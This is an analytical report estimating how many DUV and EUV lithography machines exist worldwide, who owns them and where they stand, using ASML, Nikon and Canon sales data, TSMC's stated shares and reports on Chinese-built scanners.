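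Canon won large i-line orders from TSMC during the Covid pandemic, when ASML could not build enough i-line machines to meet demand, according to *Precision makes headlines, productivity wins markets* (Raaijmakers, 2026). A factory can switch makers more easily for i-line machines than for immersion machines because coarse layers tolerate larger overlay errors. Even TSMC's fleet is therefore not all ASML, which affects any count of machines by chipmaker.

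Japan's government is paying for part of a further expansion at Canon. Under a plan approved by the economy ministry (METI) and summarized in its *供給確保計画の概要* (2025) ("Outline of the supply security plan"), Canon will be able to build 71 more i-line and 55 more KrF machines a year in 2028 than in 2023. The new production lines are due to start supplying machines in April 2027. If Canon was already at full capacity when it sold 187 machines in 2023, it could build more than 300 a year by 2028.

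Canon's installed base is the weakest estimate for any large maker, because Canon gives no total, in service or shipped, to base it on. Canon sold about 660 machines from 2023 to 2025, using 232 for 2024 (derived below) and the October projection for 2025. If it sold 50 to 150 a year in the 25 years before that, and 70% of those machines survive (midway between the rates for Nikon and ASML), those years would add 875 to 2,625 machines. The total would then be about 1,500 to 3,300, with a midpoint of 2,400. Canon also sold machines before 1998, so the upper limit should be higher, perhaps 3,500. KrF machines make up a quarter of the projections for 2025 and 2026, which suggests that the midpoint consists of 600 KrF and 1,800 i-line machines.

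### Checking the sales against world totals

The world totals of 681 machines shipped in 2023 and 682 in 2024 almost certainly come from adding up the three companies' own reports, so they are not an independent check on these figures. For 2023, ASML's 449 machines, the 187 that Canon sold and the 45 from Nikon's quarterly figures for the calendar year add up to exactly 681.

The 2024 total is still useful for estimating Canon's sales. Subtracting ASML's 418 machines leaves 264. Nikon sold 32 in the calendar year, so Canon must have sold about 232, or 15 fewer than it had expected.

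| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML, including EUV | 449 | 418 | 327 |
| Canon | 187 | 232 (by subtraction) | 241 (October projection) |
| Nikon, calendar year | 45 | 32 | 28 |
| Sum | 681 | 682 | 596 |
| World market according to Nikon | – | 625 | 570 |

The last row is a better check on Canon's sales. Nikon (2026) put the world market at 625 machines in 2024 and 570 in 2025. Both totals are below the three-company sums, apparently because those sums include used machines. In 2025, ASML sold 300 new machines and Nikon sold 23. Adding Canon's 241 gives 564, six fewer than Nikon's market total. For 2024, the same method gives 623 to 638, depending on how many of its refurbished machines Nikon sold between January and March, and that range includes Nikon's 625. So Canon's sales in both years were probably close to the figures in the table.

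Nikon also forecasts a world market of 580 machines for 2026. Subtracting Canon's projected 238 and about 23 new Nikon machines leaves about 319 for ASML, which sold 153 new machines in the first half of the year.

Market researchers rely on much the same evidence. TechInsights says its *Scanner & Stepper shipments growth continues into 2026* (2026) combines companies' financial reports with information from suppliers and the firm's own analysis. It found that total shipments fell in 2025 because demand for KrF and ArF machines weakened, even as EUV shipments rose. The sums above show a 13% fall.

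### Chinese machines delivered and in use

The three-company totals leave out Chinese makers, which sell almost entirely within China. Those makers' published figures combine machines in daily production with machines that engineers are still testing, and only the machines in production add to the world's chip output.

**i-line.** The largest number comes from AMIES, a spin-off of the state-backed scanner maker Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE). According to Raaijmakers, AMIES claimed an installed base of 500 steppers at the end of 2025. That total includes steppers that print chips at the 0.35-micron generation, a 1990s technology, and others that do packaging work, such as forming the vertical connections that pass through a silicon chip. Packaging probably accounts for most of the total, since Raaijmakers's industry sources compare the machines with those of Veeco, the market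 leader in lithography for packaging, and consider them at least as reliable. But the total is the company's own claim, and neither it nor the packaging share is certain enough for a precise count.

Evidence on SMEE's KrF and dry ArF scanners is thin and partly contradictory. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* describes the SSA600, SMEE's dry ArF scanner for the 90 nm generation, as in mass production in May 2025. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, from the same outlet, says that SMEE built a prototype in 2011 and never achieved sustained commercial sales. The second account fits better with SMEE's recent sales. In December 2025, SMEE won a government contract worth about $16 million for a KrF scanner with a resolution of 110 nm and an overlay of 15 nm. ASML's KrF machines match that resolution, but its customers need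 an overlay of 6 to 7.5 nm. It would be odd for a company with a thriving dry ArF business to win a single KrF order with such modest specifications. Probably no more than tens of SMEE's KrF and dry ArF machines are in regular production.

**Immersion ArF.** In July 2026, The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai would build about five immersion scanners in 2026 and about 20 in 2027. The report, relayed in Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*, relied on two people familiar with the programme. Reuters, citing one unnamed source, identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, which was founded in 2023 and took in engineers from SMEE and a startup called Yuliangsheng.

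The first machines were due to go to SMIC and Hua Hong, two Chinese companies that make chips for other firms, and to the memory maker CXMT. All three planned to use them for trials on the production line rather than for volume output. SMIC has been testing a Yuliangsheng immersion scanner since September 2025 and aims to use it in production from 2027. Yuliangsheng had reportedly delivered three machines for testing by late 2025, but that number is unconfirmed.

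Five machines are few to call "mass production", since ASML builds about 130 immersion machines a year. Even those five depend on some critical parts from Japan. Delays at local suppliers have already held back output in 2026, so 20 machines in 2027 looks ambitious.

Speed may be a bigger obstacle than the number of machines. Neither Aishengna nor its customers have released throughput or overlay figures. Raaijmakers thinks the five are working prototypes and that any existing Chinese immersion scanner probably prints only a handful of wafers an hour, compared with the 100 or so that a commercial machine needs. If all 25 machines arrived by the end of 2027 and each printed five wafers an hour, together they would print 125 an hour, less than half the output of one ASML NXT:2050i. At 100 wafers an hour each, they would match about eight of the ASML machines. Raaijmakers is judging from outside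 the programme, but ASML's history supports his caution. After building its first immersion prototypes, ASML needed years to remove the defects that prevented volume production.

In late 2023, SMEE's backers claimed that the company had developed a 28 nm immersion scanner, then withdrew the claim, which is another reason to wait for evidence of production. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in June 2026 that a commercially viable Chinese immersion scanner that can make 7 nm chips would arrive between 2032 and 2038, with a median of 2035.

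China has a prototype EUV machine but none that prints chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed the prototype early that year and that the machine could generate EUV light. Tom's Hardware reported that it had not exposed a wafer as of August 2026. One of the light sources under development in China has reached about 100 watts, compared with about 600 in ASML's production machines. The government wants the prototype to produce chips by 2028, but Reuters's sources considered 2030 more realistic.

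| Chinese-built class | Delivered | In production use |
|---|---|---|
| i-line | About 500 by end of 2025 (company claim) | Probably most, largely in packaging |
| KrF and dry ArF | Unknown, probably tens at most | Unknown, probably fewer |
| Immersion ArF | About three test machines by late 2025 (unconfirmed), with about five planned for 2026 | None confirmed |
| EUV | One laboratory prototype | None |

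### All makers together

Adding these estimates to ASML's fleet gives a world total for DUV machines at the end of 2025.

| Class | ASML | Nikon | Canon | Chinese makers | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion ArF | 1,550 | 175 | 0 | 0 | 1,725 |
| Dry ArF | 600 | 250 | 0 | Few | 850 |
| KrF | 2,100 | 525 | 600 | Few | 3,225 |
| i-line | 1,650 | 2,050 | 1,800 | 500 | 6,000 |
| All DUV | 5,900 | 3,000 | 2,400 | 500 | 11,800 |

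The total could plausibly be 10,000 to 15,000, with most of the uncertainty coming from old Nikon and Canon machines. The immersion count, about 1,500 to 2,000, is much more certain because ASML made nine out of ten of those machines.

ASML has a larger share of new immersion scanner sales than of the machines in use. In calendar 2025 it sold 131 and Nikon sold two, which gives ASML 98.5%, close to the 98.7% that Tom's Hardware quotes from the AI Futures Project. Applying that share to the installed base would put Nikon's immersion fleet at about 20 machines, fewer than the 33 it sold in the four years to March 2017 alone.

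## The EUV fleet and who owns it

ASML sold 318 EUV machines from 2015 to 2025, and about 300 were in place at chipmakers and research centres at the start of 2026. This count is much more certain than the DUV count, because ASML made every EUV machine and most are less than seven years old. TSMC owns a little over half of them. The split between owners is less certain than the total, since TSMC is the only chipmaker known to have stated its share.

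### Machines sold each year

The figures up to 2019 are from *TSMC* (Cutress, 2020), which compiled them from ASML's financial reports. The later figures are from ASML's annual reports and include High-NA machines.

| Year | EUV machines sold | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2 | 2 |
| 2016 | 4 | 6 |
| 2017 | 10 | 16 |
| 2018 | 18 | 34 |
| 2019 | 26 | 60 |
| 2020 | 31 | 91 |
| 2021 | 42 | 133 |
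| 2022 | 40 | 173 |
| 2023 | 53 | 226 |
| 2024 | 44 | 270 |
| 2025 | 48 | 318 |
| 2026, first half | About 32 (estimate) | About 350 |

The 2026 figure is an estimate from revenue. ASML's EUV sales in the second quarter came to €3.8 billion, including one High-NA machine (StatementDog, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026, a transcript of the company's earnings call). A High-NA machine costs about $400 million, or €350 million (LaPedus, *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*, 2026). The remaining €3.45 billion corresponds to 14 to 17 ordinary machines at €200 million to €240 million each. ASML's revenue from all systems was slightly lower in the first quarter (€6.3 billion) than in the second (€6.6 billion), so about 32 EUV machines is a reasonable estimate for the half-year.

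The running total of 173 EUV machines at the end of 2022 is lower than the 200 or so assumed in the DUV count. Machines sold before 2015 explain part of the difference. More of it arises because ASML was then shipping many EUV machines before it had finished testing them, and it recognised those sales only once the customer had accepted the machine. Even if the true number was 173, the DUV estimate would rise by only 27 machines, or half a percent.

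### Sold, installed and producing

In March 2026, Dylan Patel, who runs the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, put the number of EUV machines in use at about 300 in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. That is about 10% lower than the roughly 334 machines ASML had sold by the end of that month.

Installation time could account for most of the gap. An EUV machine arrives in parts, and Cutress learned on a 2018 visit to the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries that assembly and calibration take up to six months. ASML sold about 28 machines in the six months to March 2026. If none of those was running yet, 306 machines were running. Subtracting the six machines from 2015 and 2016, which were slow and are probably no longer used in production, leaves 300.

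The two counts agree more closely than the evidence justifies. Six months is an upper limit for installation, and it dates from a time when few engineers had installed an EUV machine. Assuming three months instead would give 312. The delay also doesn't apply to machines whose sale ASML recognises only after the customer accepts them, because they are already installed when they enter the accounts. Patel's figure is a round number and could easily be off by 10 or 20. Still, neither count is missing a large group of machines.

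The table leaves out the earliest machines. ASML shipped two prototypes in 2006, one to imec, a chip research centre in Belgium, and one to a research centre in Albany, New York. Pre-production machines followed from 2010. ASML probably made a dozen or more of these early machines, and few if any could still print wafers at a useful speed.

Some installed machines don't make chips for sale. Research centres use theirs to test resists and masks, and chipmakers keep others on development lines for processes that are years from production. If 15 to 25 machines do such work, about 280 of the 300 installed were producing chips for sale at the start of 2026. A chipmaker can switch a machine from development to production, though, so an estimate of the maximum possible chip output should start from all 300.

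Cutress reported that GlobalFoundries bought two early EUV machines and installed one, but sold both after giving up on its 7 nm process. ASML's sales figures would not show where the two machines went.

### Testing TSMC's stated share

TSMC said it had 42% of the world's installed EUV machines in 2019 and about 50% in 2020. At a symposium in May 2024, it put its share at 56% and said its number of machines had grown tenfold since 2019. *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success* (Shilov, 2024) dates the 56% to 2024 in the text but to 2023 in a table of TSMC's data. The table is almost certainly right, because it also gives TSMC's EUV wafer output for the same year as the 56%, and TSMC could not have known its full 2024 output in May.

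ASML had sold 60 EUV machines by the end of 2019, so a 42% share would be about 25. Ten times that would be 250, more than the 226 machines ASML had sold to all customers by the end of 2023. TSMC must therefore have been counting from a lower number, probably from early 2019, just before it began volume production with EUV.

ASML had sold 23 EUV machines by the middle of 2018. Allowing six months for installation, about that many would have been in place at the start of 2019, and TSMC's 42% share would have been about 10. Tenfold growth would bring TSMC to about 100 machines. If those were 56% of the world's total, the total would be about 179.

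That falls between the running totals for the end of 2022 (173) and the end of 2023 (226). Allowing six months for installation, about 200 machines would have been in place at the end of 2023, so 179 is about 10% too low. One more machine at the start would close nearly all of the gap:

| TSMC's machines in early 2019 | World total then, at 42% | TSMC's machines in 2023 | World total in 2023, at 56% |
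|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24 | 100 | 179 |
| 11 | 26 | 110 | 196 |
| 12 | 29 | 120 | 214 |
| 13 | 31 | 130 | 232 |

Eleven or twelve machines fit both ends, so the shares are consistent with ASML's sales. But the tenfold growth figure is rounded, so it narrows the world total only to about 180 to 215 machines.

The 50% figure for 2020 is easier to check. TSMC calculated it from ASML's public statements and its own purchase records. ASML had sold 71 machines by the middle of that year, and Cutress estimated that TSMC had 30 to 35 of them. TSMC also claimed to have processed about 60% of all EUV wafers to date, so its machines had processed more wafers on average than other companies' machines.

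TSMC's 56% share equals 127 of the 226 EUV machines sold by the end of 2023. ASML sold another 92 in 2024 and 2025. If TSMC bought 43% to 56% of those, it added 40 to 52, for a total of 167 to 179. The 43% is based on a forecast by Krish Sankar, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen whom LaPedus quotes. Sankar expects TSMC to get 38 of the 88 EUV machines that ASML will deliver in 2027. Scaling from the 318 machines sold to the 300 in place gives TSMC about 165, or 55%, at the end of 2025.

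TSMC's share of EUV machines is probably falling because DRAM makers are buying more of them. In July 2026, ASML (2026) expected its revenue from memory makers to grow by 75% that year and its revenue from advanced logic by about 25%. Its third-quarter sales were €3.7 billion in Taiwan and €3.6 billion in South Korea, where the two largest DRAM makers are based, according to Huxiu's *每天净赚4亿，阿斯麦仍有烦恼* (2026) ("Earning 400 million a day, ASML still has worries"). Those sums include DUV machines and services, so they show the direction of the change better than its size. If Sankar is right about 2027, TSMC will own about half of the world's EUV machines at the end of that year.

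### The other owners

About 135 machines remain for everyone else, and the evidence on how to divide them is thin.

**SK Hynix**, the Korean memory maker, announced a contract in February 2021 to buy EUV machines from ASML for 4.75 trillion won, then about $4.3 billion, by the end of 2025. At $180 million to $215 million each, that would buy 20 to 24 machines. SK Hynix already had at least one and may have bought more outside the contract, so 25 is a fair estimate of its fleet.

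**Intel** probably owns about 30 EUV machines. In 2020, Cutress had seen predictions that it owned at least ten but could not confirm them. Intel has since equipped production lines in Ireland and Arizona, in addition to its development site in Oregon. It has also cut its spending sharply, which makes a very large fleet less likely.

**Micron**, an American company, was the last of the three big DRAM makers to adopt EUV and needs only a few EUV exposures per wafer. A dozen machines would be plenty for its first EUV generation.

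**Samsung** was the first company to make chips with EUV, and it uses the machines for both logic and DRAM. Subtracting the other owners' machines from the total leaves about 60 for Samsung, so any error in the other estimates also affects this one.

Rapidus, a Japanese start-up with government backing, received its first EUV machine in December 2024 and is still preparing for volume production. It probably had one to three machines at the end of 2025. Research centres such as imec and the one in Albany have a few more.

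| Owner | EUV machines in place, end of 2025 | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 165 | 150–180 | Stated share, updated with sales |
| Samsung | 60 | 40–80 | Subtraction |
| Intel | 30 | 15–45 | Early reports and later factories |
| SK Hynix | 25 | 20–35 | Value of the 2021 contract |
| Micron | 12 | 6–20 | Late adoption |
| Research centres | 6 | 3–10 | Known sites |
| Rapidus | 2 | 1–3 | First delivery in late 2024 |
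| Total | 300 | 285–315 | Sales, less installation and retirement |

More buyers may follow. ASML has discussed capacity with Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory, according to *ASML gains after Q2 beat, raises 2026 outlook on AI chip demand* (2026). The machines for 2027 are almost sold out, and Huxiu estimates that delivery takes 12 to 18 months from the order, so a new buyer would probably have to wait until 2028.

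### Where the machines stand

Most EUV machines are in Taiwan and South Korea, at fewer than ten sites. The estimates below divide each owner's total among its known factories.

| Country | EUV machines, end of 2025 | Range | Main sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 160 | 145–175 | TSMC in Tainan (Fab 18), Taichung (Fab 15), Hsinchu and Kaohsiung; Micron in Taichung |
| South Korea | 85 | 65–105 | Samsung in Hwaseong and Pyeongtaek; SK Hynix in Icheon |
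| United States | 35 | 20–50 | Intel in Hillsboro, Oregon, and Chandler, Arizona; TSMC in Phoenix, Arizona; Albany |
| Ireland | 8 | 4–15 | Intel in Leixlip |
| Japan | 7 | 4–12 | Micron in Hiroshima; Rapidus in Chitose |
| Belgium and the Netherlands | 5 | 3–8 | imec in Leuven; the laboratory that ASML and imec share in Veldhoven |
| China | 0 | – | None known |

Fab 18 probably has more EUV machines than any other site, because TSMC makes both its 5 nm and 3 nm chips there. According to Sankar, TSMC is adding 3 nm capacity at Fab 18 and in Arizona, and is converting part of Fab 15 from 28 nm to 3 nm. He also mentions a possible 3 nm factory in Japan, which could quickly make TSMC the largest EUV owner there.

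The American figure assumes that TSMC had about 12 machines in Arizona and that Intel kept 22 of its 30 in the United States. Neither company has confirmed those numbers. The American total should grow faster than most, because Samsung is also equipping a factory in Taylor, Texas.

Europe's total has probably not changed since the end of 2025. ASML said in September that it had sold nothing there during 2026 (Shilov, 2026, *ASML says it sold 'absolutely nothing' in Europe in 2026*). Intel could still move machines to Ireland from another site, which would not appear in ASML's sales.

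#### The evidence on China

ASML says it has never delivered an EUV machine to China. The machines need an export licence from the Dutch government, which has not granted one for China. SMIC ordered a machine, but Cutress wrote in 2020 that, as far as he knew, American restrictions had prevented its installation.

Neither ASML's revenue nor the estimates by owner can settle the question. ASML's sales in China in the third quarter of 2026 were about €2.7 billion, or 23% of its total, which would have paid for a dozen EUV machines. The estimates by owner are too imprecise to reveal an error of one or two machines, since the range for Samsung alone is wider than that.

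Practical obstacles make a hidden EUV machine in China unlikely. A buyer would have to get a machine the size of a bus past customs, assemble it without ASML's engineers and keep it running without ASML's spare parts. China's effort to build its own EUV machine would also make less sense if a Chinese factory already had a working production machine. Parts of EUV machines are much more likely to have reached China than a complete machine that is printing chips there.

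### High-NA machines

ASML had sold at least seven High-NA machines by the middle of 2026. It recognised the first two sales in late 2024. Huxiu puts 2025 deliveries of the ordinary 0.33-aperture machines at 44, which leaves four High-NA machines among that year's 48 EUV sales. ASML's quarterly statements fit that number. It recognised one High-NA sale in the third quarter (ASML (2025)) and two in the fourth, according to its annual results. ASML's *Statutory Interim Report 2025* (2025) records the shipment of the first TWINSCAN EXE:5200B, the faster of the two High-NA models, in the first half of the year. ASML recognised another High-NA sale in the second quarter of 2026 and may have recognised one or two more in the first.

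Intel was the first High-NA customer and is still the furthest ahead. It finished assembling the first commercial High-NA machine in Hillsboro in 2024. By July 2026, it was using High-NA to make some of the Core Ultra Series 3 processors it sells, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). Intel has qualified certain layers of its 18A process on both kinds of EUV machine and gets the same yield (the share of chips that work) from both. 18A therefore doesn't depend on High-NA, which for now supplements Intel's other EUV machines.

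SK Hynix began receiving its first High-NA machine, an EXE:5200, in the second half of 2025, according to Dolphin Research, an investment research group. In July 2026, Samsung, Micron and TSMC were still evaluating the technology, and TSMC considered it too expensive to use soon, according to LaPedus. By October, Samsung planned to start volume production with High-NA in 2028 and TSMC around 2030, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). TSMC has also asked ASML to lead a group of companies in developing larger High-NA masks, which should arrive in the first half of the 2030s.

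Chipmakers want High-NA because it can replace multi-patterning. ASML (2026) said in April that customers had reported printing a layer with one mask instead of three and cutting its process steps from about 100 to 10. One High-NA machine might therefore do the work of more than one ordinary EUV machine on the finest layers. But few High-NA machines are in use, and most of those are still doing development work, so they currently add very little to the world's chip output.

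### Planned deliveries

ASML raised its plans for 0.33-aperture machines twice during 2026. High-NA machines come on top of these figures.

| Date of statement | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | At least 60 | At least 80 | – |
| July 2026 | About 65 | 30% more (about 85) | Another 30% under study (about 110) |
| October 2026 | About 65 | 30% more | More than another 30% sought |

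In October, Fouquet said that two increases of 30% would not be enough to meet demand. Some customers were already asking to place orders for 2029 and 2030. Sankar estimates that TSMC wants about 45 machines in 2027, seven more than he expects it to get.

If ASML meets the July plan, it will have sold about 580 EUV machines by the end of 2028, not counting new High-NA sales. That is 82% more than it had sold by the end of 2025. More than two-fifths of the machines will be less than three years old, and these newer machines will also be the fastest.

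ASML's record suggests it may fall a little short in 2027. Cutress listed its targets as 20 EUV machines for 2018, 30 for 2019, 35 for 2020 and 45 to 50 for 2021. It sold 18, 26, 31 and 42, which is 7% to 13% below target, using the low end for 2021. The same shortfall in 2027 would mean 74 to 79 machines instead of 85. ASML is more likely to meet its 2026 target, because it repeated that target in October, with less than three months of the year left.

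### More wafers from the same machines

ASML also sells upgrades that make installed machines faster. In the first half of 2025, it upgraded many TWINSCAN NXE:3800E machines at customers' factories from 195 wafers an hour to 220. In April 2026, it announced a further increase to 230. Upgrading 80 machines from 195 to 230 would add 2,800 wafers an hour, about the output of twelve new machines, without changing the fleet count.

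These upgrades reach factories faster than new machines do. ASML says that many of them are mainly software and take little machine time to install, so customers get the extra output almost at once. Demand for them has been strong. In July, ASML expected its revenue from servicing and upgrading installed machines to grow by over 30% in 2026, and in October it raised that forecast to about 50%. That revenue covers DUV as well as EUV and includes ordinary maintenance, so it can't be used to estimate how many extra wafers the upgrades yield.

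The NXE:3800F, which ASML will introduce in small numbers in 2027, should print 260 wafers an hour, 13% more than the current model. ASML has also demonstrated a 1,000-watt light source, which it expects to raise the speed of new machines to 330 wafers an hour by 2031, about 1.4 times that of the current model.

Chipmakers also find ways to get more output from their EUV machines. TSMC doubled the number of wafers that each machine processed per day between 2019 and 2023, partly by adjusting the exposure dose and the resist. It also quadrupled the life of its pellicles, the thin films that keep dust off the mask, which reduced the machines' idle time. Its total EUV output grew thirtyfold, but ten times as many machines with twice the daily output would explain only a twentyfold increase. The rest may come from rounding, or from machines that TSMC installed during 2019 and ran for only part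 of that year.

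## Where DUV machines stand by country and chipmaker

No scanner maker publishes the number of its machines in each country, so any count by country comes from dividing up the world total. The split can be based on ASML's yearly sales by customer location, or on each country's wafer capacity and a typical number of scanners per wafer. The two estimates nearly match for South Korea but differ by a factor of two for China and almost three for Taiwan.

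The estimates below cover only DUV machines that handle 300 mm wafers. About 5,500 of these were in use at the end of 2025. ASML made about 4,100 of them, Nikon perhaps 400, and Canon perhaps 1,000, though the Canon figure is a guess.

### ASML's sales by country

ASML assigns each sale to the country where the customer's factory is. A machine that Samsung buys for its plant in Xi'an counts as a sale in China, even though Samsung is Korean. The table shows total sales in billions of euros. The figures for 2020 to 2022 are from ASML's *2022 Annual Report based on US GAAP*, and the rest are from its later accounts.

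| Customer location | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Six years | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 4.7 | 7.3 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 4.4 | 8.3 | 40.9 | 29% |
| South Korea | 4.2 | 6.2 | 6.0 | 6.9 | 6.4 | 8.2 | 37.9 | 27% |
| China | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 7.3 | 10.2 | 9.5 | 34.9 | 25% |
| United States | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 17.0 | 12% |
| Japan | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 5.2 | 4% |
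| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3% |
| Singapore and rest of Asia | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 1% |
| World | 14.0 | 18.6 | 21.2 | 27.6 | 28.3 | 32.7 | 142.3 | 100% |

A single year's sales are a bad guide to where the machines are. Taiwan accounted for 15% of sales in 2024 and 26% in 2025, but its share of the world's machines can't have changed nearly that much in a year.

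Six years of sales cover only part of the fleet. ASML sold 1,848 DUV machines from 2020 to 2025, including used ones, and about 5,900 of its DUV machines are in use. Sales cover a larger share of the immersion fleet, with 615 machines sold and about 1,550 in use.

The KrF count may also be too low, based on the older sales figures. ASML sold 385 KrF machines from 2020 to 2022, or about 128 a year, more than twice the 59 a year assumed earlier. Allowing for used machines, this would raise the estimate of ASML's KrF fleet from 2,100 to about 2,250, still within the stated range. The estimate for dry ArF and i-line machines would fall by the same amount, since the total doesn't change.

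### Why euros are a poor proxy for machines

DUV machines accounted for only 40% of the €142.3 billion. EUV machines accounted for 33%, service and upgrades for 24%, and metrology tools for most of the rest.

EUV machines distort countries' shares of sales the most because they are the most expensive. In 2025, ASML earned an average of €237 million per ordinary EUV machine, €79 million per immersion machine, €27 million per dry ArF machine, €13 million per KrF machine and €6 million per i-line machine. One EUV sale therefore adds as much to a country's sales total as 18 KrF sales. Taiwan and South Korea have about four-fifths of the world's EUV machines, so their sales totals greatly overstate their purchases of DUV machines.

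Service revenue causes a similar problem. Upgrades to installed EUV machines moved a substantial part of ASML's 2025 EUV revenue from system sales to service, which raises the revenue totals of countries that already have many EUV machines. ASML also earns service revenue from moving machines between sites. When a machine moves from one country to another, both countries' fleets change, but the move doesn't appear in system sales.

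### Is China's 33% a share of revenue or of units?

According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030* (2026), China bought 33% of ASML's machines in 2025 by number of units, South Korea 25%, Taiwan 22% and the United States 12%. Zacks, an investment research firm, gives the same percentages as shares of system sales, meaning revenue from machines, excluding service, and lists 5% for Japan and 1% for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. TrendForce, a market research firm, also describes China's 33% as a share of net system sales and cites ASML's earnings presentation.

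Zacks and TrendForce are right that the yearly breakdown in ASML's *Fourth-quarter & full-year results 2025* (2026) is of "net system sales", which total €24,474 million, and not of the number of machines.

The sales figures also make it unlikely that 33% is China's share of units. At the average DUV price of €43 million, 33% of the 327 lithography machines that ASML sold in 2025, or 108 machines, would have cost €4.7 billion. That would leave nearly €5 billion of the €9.5 billion China spent for service and metrology tools. ASML's service revenue worldwide was only €8.2 billion, and most of the machines that need expensive upgrades are outside China. If 33% is China's share of system revenue, it spent €8.1 billion on machines and €1.4 billion on service, which is much more plausible.

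China's share of units must have been higher than 33%, because it bought no EUV machines. Its €8.1 billion was 63% of everything ASML earned from machines other than EUV. If Chinese factories bought the same mix of DUV machines as everyone else, they took about 175, or 54% of all the lithography machines ASML sold that year. The number depends on the mix:

- If they bought a third of the dry ArF, KrF and i-line machines, the total was about 140 (43%).
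- If they bought all of them, it was about 220 (68%).

The lower figure assumes that Chinese factories spent even more heavily on immersion machines than other buyers. ASML reported that its DUV business in China exceeded expectations in 2025, while demand for older kinds of chips stayed weak elsewhere. This fits a Chinese share of around half.

China's share of ASML's system sales fell eight percentage points in 2025, from 41%, according to ICT Business' *ASML Expects Orders to Surge in 2026*, to 33%. Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026) lists China's share of revenue as 29% for 2023, 36% for 2024 and 33% for 2025. These figures show a fall of only three points because the 36% is a share of total sales, including service, while the other two are shares of system sales.

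### Taiwan by sales

Dividing ASML's 4,100 machines by total sales would give Taiwan 29%, or about 1,180. Removing service and EUV reduces that number drastically.

The calculation starts with China because it has no EUV machines to subtract. Counterpoint Research put China's share of system sales at 15% in 2022 and 29% in 2023. If machines made up 80% of China's total spending in 2020 and 2021, about the same as in 2022, these shares and those for 2024 and 2025 imply that China spent €29.7 billion on machines from 2020 through 2025. ASML earned €60.7 billion from all non-EUV machines, including metrology tools, over the same period, so China accounted for 49% of that revenue.

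In the rest of the world, service made up an average of 27% of sales. For Taiwan, the steps are:

1. Total sales were €40.9 billion. Removing 27% for service leaves €29.7 billion.
2. Taiwan has about 160 of the 300 EUV machines in place. The same share of ASML's €46.8 billion in EUV sales is €25.0 billion, which leaves €4.7 billion.
3. That is 8% of the €60.7 billion from other machines. Taiwan's share of ASML's 4,100 DUV machines would be about 320.

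This result is fragile because it is a small difference between two large numbers. Service made up about 35% of Taiwan's sales in 2025, not 27%. If it had been 35% in all six years, only €1.6 billion would remain, enough for a share of about 110 machines. If Taiwan instead had 145 of the EUV machines, the low end of its range, the result would be about 480.

Taiwan's 22% share of system sales in 2025 came to €5.4 billion. About 22 EUV machines would account for all of that, so there is little room for DUV sales.

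### Taiwan by wafer capacity

SEMI (2023), the chip equipment industry's trade association, forecast that China would have 25% of the world's 300 mm wafer capacity in 2026, South Korea 23%, Taiwan 21%, Japan 12% and the Americas nearly 9%. That leaves about 10% for Europe, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. Asia Business Daily's *China's 12-inch Wafer Production Capacity to Surpass Korea in 4 Years* reports that SEMI forecast a world total of 9.6 million wafers a month.

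The world has 5,500 DUV machines, or 5.7 for every 10,000 wafer starts a month, and 4.3 of those 5.7 are from ASML. Taiwan has 21% of world capacity, about 2 million wafers a month, so at the world average it would have about 860 ASML machines. That is nearly three times the 320 estimated from sales.

A simple calculation shows that 5.7 is a reasonable average. A factory that starts 10,000 wafers a month starts about 333 a day. If each wafer needs 50 DUV exposure passes, the scanners must complete about 16,700 passes a day. If an average machine completes 3,000 passes a day, allowing for older models, the factory needs about 5.6 machines.

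The number of passes varies widely between process generations and types of chip. These illustrative cases use the same 3,000 wafers a day:

| DUV passes per wafer | Scanners per 10,000 wafer starts a month |
|---|---|
| 30 | 3.3 |
| 50 | 5.6 |
| 80 | 8.9 |

So a country that makes advanced processors could need more than twice as many machines as one that makes simple chips at the same capacity. SEMI's country shares combine all process generations. Its *World Fab Forecast* (2026) lists the process generation of each production line, which would allow a better estimate. It covers 1,612 existing and planned facilities, but a single copy costs non-members $5,600.

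The country forecast is also from March 2023, before the extent of China's equipment buying was clear. The newer SEMI edition confirms that China has the largest installed capacity in 2026, but its public summary doesn't give the size of the lead. If China's share is now above 25%, some other countries' shares must be lower than SEMI forecast.

### Why the results differ, and a combined estimate

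ASML's sales since 2020 show where chipmakers have been adding machines, while wafer capacity also reflects the machines they already had. Taiwan's chipmakers bought much of their DUV equipment before 2020, and TSMC can reuse DUV machines when it converts a factory to a newer process, as it is doing at Fab 15. Taiwan can therefore have a large DUV fleet while buying few new machines. Much of China's buying, by contrast, is recent. Applying its 49% share of recent sales to the whole fleet would give it about 2,000 ASML machines, twice the estimate based on its wafer capacity.

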